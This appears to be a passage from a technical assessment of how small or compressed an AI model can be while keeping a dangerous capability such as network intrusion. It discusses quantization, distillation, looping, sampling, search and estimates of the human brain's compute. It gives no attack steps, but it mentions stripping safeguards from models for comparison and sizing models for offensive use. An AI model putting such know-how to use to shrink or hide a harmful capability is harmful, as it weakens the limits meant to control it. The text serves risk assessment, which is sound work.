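In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał ran Bojie Li's test of obscure facts on 55 compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B. Versions of 20 gigabytes or more, which keep at least 5 bits per weight, scored as well as the original. Scores dropped among the 3-bit versions and fell steeply among the 2-bit ones, with the more obscure facts lost first. The same model's performance in mathematics and coding had held up at 4 bits.

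Part of the disagreement comes from the range of precisions tested. The UNICOMP experiments stopped at 4 bits, and the steep loss of facts happened below that. At 4 bits, most knowledge survived in both comparisons.

They also measured different things. The UNICOMP knowledge score combines multiple-choice tests of school and college subjects with tests of common sense. Li's questions are open-ended and cover facts that few documents mention. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them. A compressed model might therefore fail to recall a fact that it could still pick from a list.

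Multiple-choice scores also understate losses because guessing earns points. When ordinary Wanda pruning removed half of Llama's weights, its MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, or 66% of the original. Guessing earns 25%, however, and the model kept only 43% of its score above that level. Allowing for guessing narrows the gap between knowledge and reasoning but doesn't close it, because the same model kept only about a quarter of its score on each of two mathematics tests without answer options. A stricter kind of pruning, which removes two of every four neighboring weights, left MMLU at 27.6%, barely better than guessing, yet the combined knowledge score was still 61% of the original.

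Some of the damage to reasoning comes from the pruning procedure. A pruned Llama's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 37% to 55% when von Rad and colleagues calibrated the pruning with reasoning problems instead of the usual web text. They suggest that developers have tuned their methods to do well on the standard knowledge tests. The damage also depends on the base model. The similarly sized Qwen 2.5 7B lost at most 5% of its reasoning score under 4-bit rounding.

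prism-ml's results make a general rule look even less likely. The common "2-bit" file of Qwen3.6 27B follows the UNICOMP pattern. It scored 89% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, but fell from 93% to 57.5% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. The ternary version seems to do the opposite, losing six points in the knowledge category and two in mathematics. But the original was already close to full marks on several of the mathematics tests, which left little room for a difference to show. Its error rate on the AIME rose from 6.7% to 12.5%, and on MMLU-Redux from 6.6% to 12%. Both nearly doubled.

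The evidence is mixed on whether compression always removes rare facts first. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found the same pattern as Migdał when activations were rounded, and random noise had a similar effect. But a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and found larger relative losses on popular subjects than on rare ones. A model that knows few rare facts has few to lose, so some of the difference may depend on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the original score. An assessor should test the compressed model on the facts and reasoning that the dangerous task needs.

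### How the information in a model limits compression

A full model, meaning one that holds as much information as training could fit into it, cannot be stored in fewer bits than that information. At 2 bits per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter example model would hold 60 billion bits, or 7.5 gigabytes. A ternary file at 1.71 bits per weight has room for at most 86% of that, and a file at 1.125 bits for 56%, so no compression method could preserve everything at either size.

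Real models probably store fewer facts than they have room for. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7, whereas Migdał found little loss at that precision. Allen-Zhu and Li used an older rounding method and filled their models to capacity with random facts. A general-purpose model with unused capacity can tolerate more rounding error before its test scores drop.

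The precision at which a model's scores start to fall doesn't show how much information it holds, because rounding wastes bits. *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (2026) suggests that a Polish model with 11 billion parameters reached an information limit, because four unrelated compression methods, using between 2.4 and 3.58 bits per weight, all gave scores of 78% to 79% on multiple-choice questions. But such a limit should allow higher scores as the number of bits rises. The largest file had about 50% more bits per weight than the smallest, so the similar scores suggest that something else limited them.

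A limit on compressing the whole model is also a poor guide to the minimum size for one dangerous capability. The example model's 60 billion bits would include geography, sports results and dozens of languages, and an attacker could do without most of them. prism-ml's 3.9-gigabyte version has room for about 31 billion bits, and the ten million detailed facts of the earlier worked example would take up 1% of that. Ordinary quantization cannot remove only the unneeded knowledge, because it spreads its errors over everything the model has learned. Measurements of compressed models therefore give only sizes that have been demonstrated, not a lower bound.

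### Reading a claim of "almost no loss"

Such claims often rest on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Singh and colleagues found that at about 2.6 bits, perplexity rose by 45% in one model and 48% in another, but the first lost 4% of its correct definitions and the second lost 44%. Multiple-choice tests can also mislead, since a model may pick the right option without being able to write a sensible paragraph. In the Polish experiments, the model compressed with either of two methods kept its multiple-choice scores but produced incoherent text, because the software running it left out a step those methods depend on.

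An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. In the experiments with rounded activations, each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 44 to 58 right that it had previously missed. The change in the total score therefore understates how many correct answers were lost. If a dangerous task depends on one of those answers, the gains elsewhere don't help.

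Small losses in reliability compound over long tasks. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, lowering the success rate per step from 99% to 98% cuts the chance of finishing from 72% to 52%. Few tests can detect a one-point change. A model that scores 70% on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks has a margin of error of almost 10 points either way, so Migdał's finding that a 4-bit file matched the original does not rule out a loss that would matter in a long attack.

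Some kinds of damage appear only in long tasks. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models could report the latest value of something that had changed several times in a text. The models gave an outdated value in 21.5% of trials at 16 bits and 24.6% at 4 bits. During an intrusion, a model making this error might try a password that is no longer valid. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that one quantization method increased a 1.5-billion-parameter model's overthinking errors on mathematics problems, such as reaching a correct answer and then abandoning it, from 19 to 64.

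On the Terminal-Bench tasks that both versions solved, the 2-bit Qwen3.8 file wrote about a quarter more tokens than the original, and longer outputs take more computation. A strict token limit would therefore make the compressed model look weaker, while a generous one would hide the extra computation. Assessors should choose the limit based on their own running budget.

Compression can change a model's safeguards independently of its abilities. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much performance and how much safety a model retained. As in other comparisons of ability, an assessor should therefore remove the safeguards from the original and compressed models before comparing them.

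Finally, a claim of "95% retained" depends on the model used for comparison. Developers usually compare a compressed model with the original or with another compressed version of it. This shows how well the compression method works, but finding the smallest size at which a capability has been demonstrated requires comparing the compressed model with every other model that fits into the same number of bytes. By that standard, the ternary Qwen3-32B was a poor choice even where it kept more than 90% of its original score, because the uncompressed 4-billion-parameter model was just as easy to store and scored higher.

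## Estimating what a smaller model can be taught or can look up

Unlike quantization and pruning, which start from a finished model's weights, distillation needs only the finished model's outputs, so the student model can have any size or design. A small model can also make up for some missing parameters when it runs by reasoning longer, making many attempts or looking things up.

### What a student learns from its teacher

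In ordinary training, the model sees one correct next token at each position in the text. In distillation, the teacher reads the same text and gives a probability for every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the student to match those probabilities. The student's loss at each position is

−Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

Here p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

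Suppose writers follow a phrase with one word 60% of the time and another word 40% of the time. Raw text shows the student model one choice at a time, so it takes about 100 examples to estimate the proportion with a typical error of five percentage points. A good teacher model supplies both proportions in a single example. Its probabilities for unlikely tokens also carry information, such as which wrong answers are nearly right. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers do not agree on which of these effects matters most.

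Many reasoning models come from a simpler kind of distillation, in which the teacher model generates solutions and the student model trains on them as ordinary text. The student receives only the tokens that the teacher output, but the solutions include intermediate steps that books and web pages often leave out.

### Apple's scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used the first kind of distillation, based on probabilities, and fitted this formula for the student's loss:

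L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's parameter count and D_S the number of tokens the student trains on. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with the student:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L̃))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

L̃ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

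The teacher's size does not appear in the formula. A small teacher that trained for a long time and a large one that trained briefly produce equally good students if their losses are equal. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because it is harder for the student to imitate. The student therefore improves with better teachers up to a point and then gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a larger training budget for the student changes which teacher is best, even if the student stays the same size.

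The most important result for minimum sizes is that distillation never reached a lower loss than ordinary training when both had enough text or computation. Ordinary training eventually finds the best solution that the student's parameters allow, and distillation can at best equal it. Distillation therefore reduces the text or computation needed to reach a given loss at a given size, but not the smallest size that could reach that loss.

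The saving also depends on already having a teacher. Training a 3-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Running a 30-billion-parameter teacher over the same text takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP, which may or may not count under a law based on training compute. If a developer also had to train the teacher, and needed only one student, ordinary training would give a better model for the same total compute. Someone who downloads an open-weight teacher doesn't have to train one.

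These results cover two ways of learning from the same text. They do not cover training on solutions written by a teacher model, which changes the text, or on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text the student has written. The most impressive small models rely on such methods, so they can do better than the formula predicts without contradicting it.

### Small models on mathematics and code

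*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The team started with a small open-weight coding model from Alibaba. They had stronger models write several solutions to each training problem, discarded those with wrong answers or code that failed its tests, and trained the small model on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving further problems correctly, and finally trained it again on its own best solutions.

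The table compares it with larger models on a 2026 mathematics competition, a set of programming problems and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | 90.2 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | 93.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
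| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

At 16 bits per parameter, VibeThinker-3B takes up 6 gigabytes and DeepSeek V3.2 more than 1,300, yet they score about the same in mathematics and programming. The AIME mathematics contest has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. VibeThinker-3B also did well on programming contests held in the weeks before its release, whose problems it is unlikely to have seen in training. It succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 111 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

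Other teams report similar results. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter student that scored 83.3 on the 2025 AIME. In *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026), a mixture-of-experts student with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters beat its teacher, DeepSeek R1, in mathematics and code. A student can outperform its teacher if developers remove the teacher's mistakes from the training data.

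Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning with checkable answers fits into a small core, while broad knowledge needs many parameters, much as Karpathy proposed for the cognitive core. They cite the 3-billion-parameter model's weaker score on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions. But Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scored six points higher on it. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes an earlier version with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored only 46.7. The 3-billion-parameter version improved on that score by more than it did on the 2025 AIME, where the score rose from 74.4 to 91.4. The GPQA Diamond score therefore depends heavily on training and should not be taken as the most that 3 billion parameters can achieve.

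### Whether the results hold on longer tasks

Competition problems are short and self-contained, and each has an answer a program can check. Opus 4.6 did worse than VibeThinker-3B in the programming contests, but it completed an average of 16 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Nobody has shown that VibeThinker-3B can do anything comparable. Xu and colleagues tested it on mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, but not on long tasks with tools.

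Even among large models, good mathematics scores do not reliably predict how well a model does such work. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) found that some models with excellent mathematics scores were weak at the skills needed to work on a problem interactively. For example, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar mathematics scores but differed considerably in those skills.

Accumulated errors are one cause of failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolated this problem by giving models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had this weakness too, but reasoning before each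 answer reduced it.

The earlier formula pⁿ assumes a constant success rate, so it overestimates how often a model finishes if its accuracy declines along the way. If accuracy falls evenly from 99% to 95% over a 32-step attack, the model finishes about 38% of the time, compared with 72% at a steady 99%.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that become harder in six stages. The models used simple tools to search a small database, compare records and submit decisions. The last column gives the smallest open-weight model whose success rate was above 80% even after allowing for sampling error.

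| What the task requires | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 | Smallest model reliably above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80% | 4 billion |
| One tool call | 100% | 98% | 3 billion |
| Two calls, the second using the first result | 73% | 82% | None |
| Choosing the next step based on a result | 53% | 51% | None |
| Combining several sources, including conflicting ones | 40% | 42% | None |
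| Planning over up to 10 steps under lasting constraints | 0% | 10% | None |

Small models can make a single tool call reliably but struggle when several calls depend on one another. That doesn't establish a minimum size, because GPT-5 struggled too, and a 14-billion-parameter model did worse at every stage than an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family. OpenAI's later models can break into a whole network, so training can clearly overcome much of this weakness in models of some size, but no one has yet shown how small such a model can be. An assessor can use 3 billion parameters as the demonstrated size for short, checkable reasoning, but not for an attack from start to finish.

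### Reasoning for longer

A model that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems it cannot solve in one pass. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) measured accuracy on mathematics competition problems when these steps are cut short. Accuracy was 69% when answers averaged 220 words and 42% when they averaged 31.

Looped models run the same layers several times, which gives them extra steps of computation without writing anything. They hold no more facts than ordinary models of the same size but use them better. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* tested this with nested arithmetic problems of up to 24 operations, which the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model with three layers solved 11% of the longest problems, and running those layers four times raised this to 92%. A model with twelve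 different layers, which needs the same amount of computation and about four times as many parameters, solved 35%.

More loops help only up to a point. The study's 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with up to four loops. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 2% with one loop, about 50% with three or four, and 24% with eight.

Two 2026 studies estimated how many parameters looping is worth. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models and fitted a formula for their effective size:

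N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once counts the parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec counts those in the loop, and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a layer again would be as good as adding a new one, and if it were 0, looping would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. A better way of passing information between loops raised φ to 0.65, so φ is not fixed. Looping had no consistent effect on reasoning in these experiments, perhaps because the models were too small to show one.

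In this formula, the effective size keeps growing as loops are added. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, instead used a formula in which the gain levels off:

N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

N is the model's parameter count, N_loop is the number of those parameters inside the loop, and R is the number of loops. However many loops the model runs, it gains at most κ₁ × N_loop effective parameters. Chen and colleagues fitted their formula and one without this ceiling to models with up to eight loops, then used both to predict the loss at 16 loops. The typical error was 0.009 with the ceiling and 0.031 without it. Mixture-of-experts models had a higher ceiling than dense models, probably because the router can choose different experts on each pass.

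They then compared a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters to an ordinary model with 2.9 billion, using equal training compute. With four loops, the smaller model scored 41.5% on grade-school mathematics, close to the larger model's 42.9%, and did slightly better on a set of reasoning puzzles. On trivia questions, it scored 27.1%, against 39.8% for the larger model. Part of that gap may arise because the looped model was trained on only half as many tokens. Still, the result fits the view that extra computation can replace parameters used for reasoning more easily than those used for facts.

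*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) proves that for any number N, there are sets of N questions with one-token answers that a model can memorize only if its parameter count grows in proportion to N, even if it writes out its reasoning first. With T possible tokens and q decimal digits per parameter, the minimum parameter count is proportional to N × ln(T) / q.

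The counting bound still applies when a model reasons before answering, because the weights determine the reasoning as well as the answer. Ten million incompressible facts of 30 bits each therefore still need 37.5 megabytes, however long the reasoning is.

The proof uses a simplified transformer and applies only to some sets of questions. It doesn't extend to answers that follow a rule, because a model can work those out one step at a time instead of storing them. Yu and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning probably won't help with difficult problems that have no known algorithm. This doesn't follow from their proof, since a problem can contain useful patterns that nobody has yet turned into an algorithm.

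### Sampling a small model many times

Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts, and the 30-billion-parameter example model succeeds in 70%. If their answers are equally long, ten attempts by the small model take as much arithmetic as one by the large model. Whether the ten attempts are more useful than the large model's one depends on how well a person or program can check the answers.

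Assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, and that the user takes the first answer it accepts. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after n attempts is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f) × (1 − ((1 − p) × (1 − f))^n)

The first part is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer.

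| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Success with 10 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 100% |
| 1% | 87% | 96% |
| 10% | 69% | 71% |
| One-third | 43% | 43% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

With the same amount of computation, the small model beats the large one only if the checker accepts fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. If the checker accepts one-third of them, additional attempts are almost useless. Qwen3 32B made errors at that rate on AISLE's repaired code, raising one false alarm in three runs.

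The calculation also assumes the small model has the same chance of solving every problem. If its 20% average means it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, it still solves only 20% even with a perfect checker. Real models fall between these two cases.

VibeThinker-3B scored higher when it checked its own work. Xu and colleagues had it attempt each problem 32 times, pick out five key claims from each attempt and judge whether they were true. They weighted each attempt by the share of its claims that passed, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim cut its weight to about a third. The answer with the greatest total weight won. This raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME from 94.3 to 97.1, removing about half of its errors. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 70.2 to 72.9, removing only 9% of the errors. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can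 check a calculation by repeating it, but it can't recognize a false claim about chemistry if it hasn't learned the chemistry.

Generating 32 answers from a 3-billion-parameter model takes as much arithmetic as generating one equally long answer from a dense 96-billion-parameter model, not counting the work of checking them. The smaller model's file is still only 6 gigabytes, so repeated sampling matters most where storage is scarce and computation is plentiful.

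Dangerous tasks differ in how easily someone can check the result. An attacker can run an exploit on a private copy of the software and see at once whether it works. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, which limits the number of tries. Checking a laboratory procedure can take weeks of work, so sampling a small model thousands of times would mostly produce untested suggestions.

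### What search can and cannot replace

Search can replace many parameters on questions of fact, as a comparison of two older models shows. In 2022, Izacard and colleagues at Meta gave Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model, the ability to retrieve passages of text. After training on just 64 examples, it answered 42% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google. That was about three points more than PaLM, which had no search but had about 50 times as many parameters (540 billion).

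*AgentFloor* suggests that a model much smaller than that can run a simple search. A 3-billion-parameter model completed 88% of the tasks that needed one tool call. If a job required ten such look-ups, each with the same chance of success and no retries, the model would complete all ten only 28% of the time. Both figures are probably too high for real searches, because the tests used a small, tidy database and the open web also contains irrelevant and false pages.

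Searching for facts saves storage only if they are stored on someone else's machine. Ten million facts written as 100-byte sentences take up a gigabyte, compared with the earlier estimate of 150 megabytes for storing the same number in 8-bit weights. A compact database would be smaller than the sentences, but a model that has to work offline may still gain little by carrying its facts as text. An assessor should add the size of any text or database the model carries to the size of the model file.

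Some facts, such as the layout of a company's private network, are unpublished. Even a trillion-parameter model wouldn't know that layout unless the details had leaked into its training text. Models of every size have to discover it by probing the network, which is a skill. Unpublished facts are therefore of little use in estimating the minimum size, except where a developer has trained a model on private data.

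Tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and seldom write down, is harder to replace. An example is noticing that an experiment is starting to go wrong. Even complete written instructions would not make all models equally capable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* in effect gave its models a perfect search engine, and the larger ones still got much further.

A model also has to know what to look for. Suppose the useful page is one of a million, each 1,000 tokens long. A 3-billion-parameter model would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to read them all. If it knows enough about the subject to narrow the search to ten pages, it needs only 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 100,000 times less. Narrowing the search that far takes log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information, which is less than one detailed fact contains. But the model has to narrow it correctly for each new problem, and that takes a broad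 understanding of the subject. A model without that understanding could read every page instead, but only if it can recognize the right one.

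## Checking the estimate against the human brain

Nobody has proved a useful minimum size for a model with a given skill, and measurements of trained models show only what current methods achieve. The human brain offers a check from outside machine learning. Some people can break into computer networks, so the storage and computation their brains use must be enough for that skill. An estimate of those amounts in bytes and FLOP would serve as a demonstrated size rather than a lower bound, because a smaller system might also be enough.

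The conversion is difficult, and the estimates differ enormously. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A single dangerous capability might need much less.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's arithmetic

In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Joe Carlsmith summarizes his study of how much arithmetic would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

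Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, and that the brain's other forms of signaling add little.

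He also tried scaling up from the retina, whose function computers can partly imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Because these results vary so widely, the figure of 10¹⁵ is a considered guess.

Carlsmith compares the exercise to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. If 100,000 bricks would do the old bridge's job, the new one needs no more than that, and a better design might use fewer.

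### Byrnes's case for a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's work and reaches a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives 75% odds that a gaming computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI that works at human speed and has the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent about three years making it efficient.

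Byrnes puts the number of signals at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second and allows 1 FLOP for each. He considers the resulting 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper limit, because an AI would not have to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, close to Byrnes's limit. Reaching Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ would take about 12 of these cards.

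Byrnes also argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or one bit per thousand of its roughly 100 trillion synapses. He guesses that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still contain 100 times as much information about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and the like as any person knows. At that ratio, a person's knowledge of these subjects would take up 1 gigabyte. Since about a tenth of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) stores this kind of knowledge, the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives about the same total.

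According to Byrnes, the brain needs so many synapses to store so little information because synapses also do calculations. If one piece of information takes part in 1,000 calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it, while a computer can store it once and reuse it.

The weakest step is the guess that GPT-3 stores 100 times as much knowledge as a person. If the true ratio were 10, the estimate would rise to 100 gigabytes. Byrnes also assumes that the rest of the cortex stores information about as densely as the part he compares with GPT-3.

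One hundred billion bits is 12.5 gigabytes. At the 2 bits per parameter measured in trained models, a model needs 50 billion parameters to hold that much information. Those parameters occupy 100 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 50 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so even if Byrnes is right about the brain, the card can hold such a system only if it stores information about twice as densely as Allen-Zhu and Li's 8-bit models.

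### Byrnes's corrections

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his storage limit tenfold, to about 100 gigabytes (a trillion bits). A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text alone would take up about 3 gigabytes compressed, and possibly much more.

A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, or 500 billion parameters at 2 bits each. That much information cannot fit in the card's memory in any form. Byrnes kept his odds the same, saying his earlier reasoning had left enough slack. This is defensible if the true figure is well below the new limit, which it may be because a scientist doesn't need Peek's memory. The odds could also hold if most of the information stayed in slower memory until needed. Byrnes points out that people often need a reminder before they recall something, which suggests most memories are inactive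 at any moment.

He also corrected himself for confusing how much information a brain has learned with how much it can store. The extra capacity may help with learning. Byrnes suggests that the brain keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. A model that has finished learning could discard these hypotheses, but one that has to keep learning while in use might need the space.

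### Memory traffic and sparse operations

Jacob Cannell, who has studied neuroscience and programmed graphics processors, thinks memory is the main obstacle. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that one 2021 graphics processor can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed but has less than a thousandth of the memory, counting about 5 bits per synapse. About 1,000 processors could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it at once. That is an average of about one processor per copy, but running even one copy would need about 1,000 processors.

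Cannell gives somewhat lower memory figures in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. The table compares them with Byrnes's estimates and the capacity of one card.

| Resource | Byrnes | Cannell | One RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per second | 10¹⁴ FLOP | 10¹⁴ sparse operations, or perhaps 10¹⁶ ordinary FLOP | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP |
| Storage | 10 GB, later 100 GB | 10,000 GB | 24 GB |
| Values read from memory per second | No fixed number | 10¹⁴ | About 10¹², at one byte each |

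The two figures for arithmetic in Cannell's column differ because the brain's connections are sparse. Each neuron connects to a tiny share of the others, so a complete table of connections would be mostly zeros. Graphics cards work fastest on complete tables, but they take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

Memory traffic is a problem because a processor has to fetch a weight before using it. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second. At that rate, it could read Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, or his revised 100 gigabytes 10 times a second if all 100 were in the card's fast memory. But if each of the brain's 10¹⁴ operations per second needed its own byte from memory, the card would be 100 times too slow.

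These objections are strong against a program that copies the brain's wiring, but Byrnes has in mind a program that does the same job with a compact store of information. According to Byrnes, Cannell replies that the more tightly a system compresses its memory, the more computation it needs to use that memory.

Byrnes tests this against GPT-3. If the tenth of the cortex that does similar work takes 0.3 seconds to produce a thought, it uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that GPT-3 needs only a tenth as much, 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, to process a token and learn from it, although it stores its knowledge far more compactly. His figure for GPT-3 is too low. At 6 FLOP per parameter, the total is about 10¹² FLOP, or a third of the cortex's figure. A token is also a poor match for a thought. The comparison provides no evidence that the brain's extra synapses save a great deal of arithmetic, but it is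 too rough to rule this out.

Byrnes lists this as one of the more likely ways he could be wrong. If the number of synapses does determine how much memory an AGI needs, he says, the requirement could be 10 to 100 terabytes, hundreds or thousands of times the card's capacity.

### Much lower guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that a far smaller machine might be enough. In a 2021 conversation published by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said human researchers might eventually get an AGI to run on a 1995 home computer. He thought this could be about the limit of their ingenuity, and that getting close to it might take a hundred years or a thousand. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a computer chip from 1982.

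In that conversation, Yudkowsky argued that switching to a different algorithm often saves much more than making an existing one efficient. He gives further reasons in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate this parallel work one step at a time, but many slow processors cannot always imitate a long chain of steps. Chips are also more precise than neurons. He says that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow, and that its software is probably far from optimal too.

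These are good reasons to expect that an AGI could use less computation than a brain, but none of them implies that a 1995 home computer would be enough. Even a desktop computer from the late 1990s could perform only about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per second, roughly 600,000 times less than Byrnes's estimate.

The counting bound gives a firmer test of the 286. Byrnes notes that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, or about 134 million bits. The ten million detailed facts in the earlier example take up 300 million bits, so they would not fit. A hard disk could hold them, and a cleverer program might derive some of them instead of storing them. But if an ability requires that much incompressible information, no algorithm can provide it from the 286's memory alone.

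Joshua Cogliati asks how weak a computer must be before we can be sure that no AGI could run on it, and puts the threshold at roughly the level of a home computer from 1985. Cogliati argues that the weaker Commodore 64, with 64 kilobytes of memory, has too little storage. An uncompressed vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit, even without definitions, and neither would a useful simulation of molecules. Cogliati expects that someone could also prove that 512 kilobytes is too little for fluent language.

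A 1995 computer could hold the genome of a simple bacterium (about 1.3 million base pairs) along with a model of the atoms in its largest protein. Cogliati thinks this might be enough for a program to start designing better hardware for itself, so it would be very hard to prove such a computer safe.

At 2 bits per base pair, the genome takes up about 330 kilobytes, so it would also fit in a 512-kilobyte machine. But storing a genome doesn't require knowing how to design one, so the example shows little about what either computer could do. The vocabulary argument is closer to a true lower bound because it identifies information that a fluent speaker must have. However, it applies only to abilities that require fluent language, and finding flaws in software might not require it.

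### How much room for improvement the brain leaves

Cannell disputes Yudkowsky's claim about energy in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He calculates that a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave each synaptic operation with too little energy to work reliably, unless engineers built an exotic kind of computer with serious drawbacks. He thinks the brain is close to the best design possible within its practical constraints.

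Even if he is right, this is weak evidence about the smallest possible AI, because a brain could use almost the least possible energy per signal and still send far more signals than a better algorithm would need.

Cannell's argument about software is more relevant. Evolution has tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distantly related species. Researchers have since rediscovered many of them. He also points to video games, where programmers got close to the limits of each new generation of hardware within a few years. He concludes that a sudden improvement by several factors of ten is unlikely.

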